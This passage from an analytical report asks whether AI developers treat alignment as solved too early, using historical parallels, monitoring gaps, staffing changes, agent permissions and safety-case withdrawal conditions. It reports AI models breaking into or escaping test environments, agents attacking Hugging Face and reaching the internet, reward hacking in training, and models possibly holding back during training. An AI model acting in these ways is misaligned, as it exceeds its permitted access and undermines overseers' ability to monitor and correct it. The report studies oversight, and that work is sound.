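This calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations that arise in real use. Challenger's launch was far colder than any before it, so even 12 percent was not a safe upper limit for that morning. Alignment tests can break the assumption too. Suppose researchers run 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they effectively have 20 trials, not 1,000, and the limit is about 14 percent. If they trained the model on similar scenarios, or the model recognises the test, the limit may not apply to real use, and more runs won't fix that.

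A clean record is much better evidence when people have searched hard for failures. Health workers looked for smallpox for two years before WHO declared it gone. AI's record in 2026 was clean partly because few people were looking. The office of US Rep. Casar notes in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's hacking incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models.

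Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers read one transcript in ten and three transcripts contain a break-in, they have a 73 percent chance of missing all three.

Anthropic blames the incidents partly on two faults in its models: they interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their belief that they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards. Human reviewers had also dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. As with the O-ring damage, people knew about an anomaly and carried on while it caused no disaster. One difference is that Anthropic had described the models' faults publicly, so outsiders could see them too.

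### Cuts in monitoring, money and staff

Mauritius stopped regular malaria testing after officials certified that the disease was gone, and malaria returned. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it monitored fewer agents, or gave outside testers less access, because recent results had been good.

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models after bad results, so a count of outside tests in August 2026 could have wrongly suggested that the company was treating its alignment methods as solutions too soon. The tests resumed after Anthropic asked outside testers to accept stricter rules. Testers now have to check that a task is solvable, tell the model exactly what it may access, and monitor it while it works. Anthropic also built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it extended monitoring to most of its own use of agents.

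Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. This was a serious gap, but if the filters had never run on those chats, Anthropic can't have removed them because of good results.

Outsiders have gained more access to AI companies. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports in both 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Much of this access remains voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. *Policy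 can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which would make access harder to withdraw.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi says he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports. He changed his mind because the August 2026 report disclosed alarming facts that the company could have withheld. Publishing failures is good evidence that a company isn't complacent, though readers can't tell what it has left out.

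Cuts to staff and funding are a harder sign to judge. If Mary Barber was right, hospitals neglected hygiene after penicillin arrived. Swaziland cut its malaria staff after early success. For AI, the relevant evidence is headcount and spending on each approach over several years. A reorganisation can look like a cut without being one, and a company may lose safety staff for reasons unrelated to success.

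OpenAI's changes in 2026 illustrate both difficulties. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety with research. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July.

OpenAI denies this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately. Constantin found no sign that anyone lost their job, but points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. That is a reasonable worry after Challenger, although OpenAI says all these staff report to one head of safety, Saachi Jain.

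OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

None of this suggests that OpenAI considered alignment solved. It split up the Preparedness team weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the reported reason was streamlining before a stock market listing. A company can still lose protection this way, but the cause would be commercial pressure rather than a premature declaration of victory.

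In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training models to safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, before anyone had discovered the April break-in. Anthropic says that its security work had overlooked tests, especially those that other organisations ran. This suggests that teams can meet even strict criteria too early if the criteria leave out the area where things are going wrong.

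### Wider permissions

One sign is that a company gives its AI agents more freedom because they seem safer. This resembles risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel protected. Many US states raised their speed limits as cars became safer, though nobody has shown that safer cars were the reason. With AI, the things to watch are which systems agents can reach, which actions they can take without a person's approval, and the company's stated reasons for any change. Removing an approval step because the model did well in alignment tests is a warning sign. If the company gives agents more freedom but adds a second model to check their actions, total exposure may not have risen.

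Anthropic gave its agents more work before it had adequate protection. It says that by April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it used so many autonomous agents internally, and that it responded by moving staff to security. It doesn't say that good alignment results led to the growth in exposure. Other companies may have made similar choices without describing them.

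Agents are probably also speeding up AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protection if AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. But the policy compares progress with the fastest long period before AI contributed much to research, so doubling last year's speed does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold.

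Amodei wants the law to limit this kind of exposure. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to find problems, even if the developer believed it had already found them all.

### Results that would make a developer stop

Before the measles outbreaks in North America, health officials had already set the rule for losing elimination status, so they couldn't explain the outbreaks away. An AI developer could also set a rule in advance, for example that it will stop relying on automated audits if they miss more than a fifth of the faults researchers have planted.

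Anthropic's policy used to require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but did not lower any of its existing protections. Many of its new safety goals are public targets that it will grade itself on, not firm commitments.

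Anthropic (2026) argued that one company can't meet the highest standards alone, that the political climate is hostile to regulation, and that the science of testing models is too undeveloped to show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

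Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also gave competition as one of the reasons. None of these reasons amounts to a claim that the problem is solved, but the effect may be similar, because a developer without a firm rule can decide after each bad result that it isn't bad enough to act on.

One condition that remains in Anthropic's current policy requires the company to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This condition concerns the pace of development and does not name a test result that would make Anthropic give up a training method.

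Anthropic has reversed course without having published a threshold for doing so. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. These decisions are better evidence that it will reverse course again than a promise would be. But they depended on staff noticing a problem and being willing to lose the time, and competition could make that harder.

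### Safety cases with conditions for withdrawal

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Because the argument consists of separate claims, its writers can record next to each one which result would defeat it and what the company must then do.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers train it through debate, in which two AIs argue over an answer and a person judges them. The safety case rests on four claims, and each suggests a condition for withdrawal. The conditions in the right-hand column are illustrations:

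| Claim | A result that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Further training finds a strategy that earns much more reward |
| A model that debates this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases | Experts find more mistakes than that in a random sample of answers |
| The error rate stays below a set limit during use | A regular check finds a rate above the limit |
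| The company can tolerate that many errors | The agent gains access to the internet or to another system that it was not supposed to reach |

To support a limit of one error in 1,000 answers, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 random answers and find no errors, by the 3/*n* rule. That is feasible if people can tell which answers are wrong. But developers would use debate because people can't always judge a very capable model's work, so the check might miss the errors that matter most.

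The last claim is easier to test. In the sketch, the research agent works in a data centre without an outside connection, and developers reset it after each job. If the agent got onto the internet, the safety case would fail even if all its answers had been correct. A company that had written down this condition would have had a clear reason to stop a test like OpenAI's in July as soon as agents reached the internet.

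Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines. Developers would need, among other things, evidence that a model is not holding back during training, and nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aviation, engineers build a safety case from the start of design until the aircraft is retired. Passengers can trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout, not just because test planes didn't crash. AI developers mostly start a safety case when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because they have found nothing wrong with it.

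A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves what a company was going to do anyway. Feakins and colleagues point to AI researchers who took safety cases to mean that testing can stop once a developer has made one convincing argument. They reply that British military practice requires checks for as long as the equipment is in service. Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he says make people reason worse.

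The criticism is fair, but many of these safety cases are explicitly sketches of future arguments, and Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests behind them are often rigorous. Anthropic's account of how it checks its training environments is closer to the evidence they ask for, because it covers decisions made long before release. Conditions for withdrawal would help with paper safety only if someone other than the product's managers could enforce them. Otherwise a company could rewrite a condition when a result came close to triggering it.

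### How the historical cases score

The scores below are this report's own judgement. A 0 means little sign, 1 means some sign or disputed evidence, 2 means a clear sign, and a question mark means too little evidence to score. The antibiotics column covers hospitals in the first years of penicillin, the malaria column covers Sri Lanka, and the alignment column mainly covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

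The columns shouldn't be added up, because the signs overlap and some matter more than others. A high score is also not always a criticism. Smallpox has two clear signs because governments stopped vaccinating and left more people without immunity, but they had first searched the world for the disease. Sri Lanka has the same two signs for ending its malaria spraying, but it had not searched well enough.

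| Sign | Seat belts | Antibiotics | Antivirus | Malaria | Smallpox | Alignment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims go beyond what people tested | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence comes mostly from tests that designers worked to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody has measured the gap between tests and use | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People treat a clean record as proof | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
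| Monitoring falls after good results | 0 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money, staff or other protection is withdrawn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | ? |
| Exposure or permissions grow because of the method | ? | 1 | ? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No stated result would reverse the decision | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | 2 |
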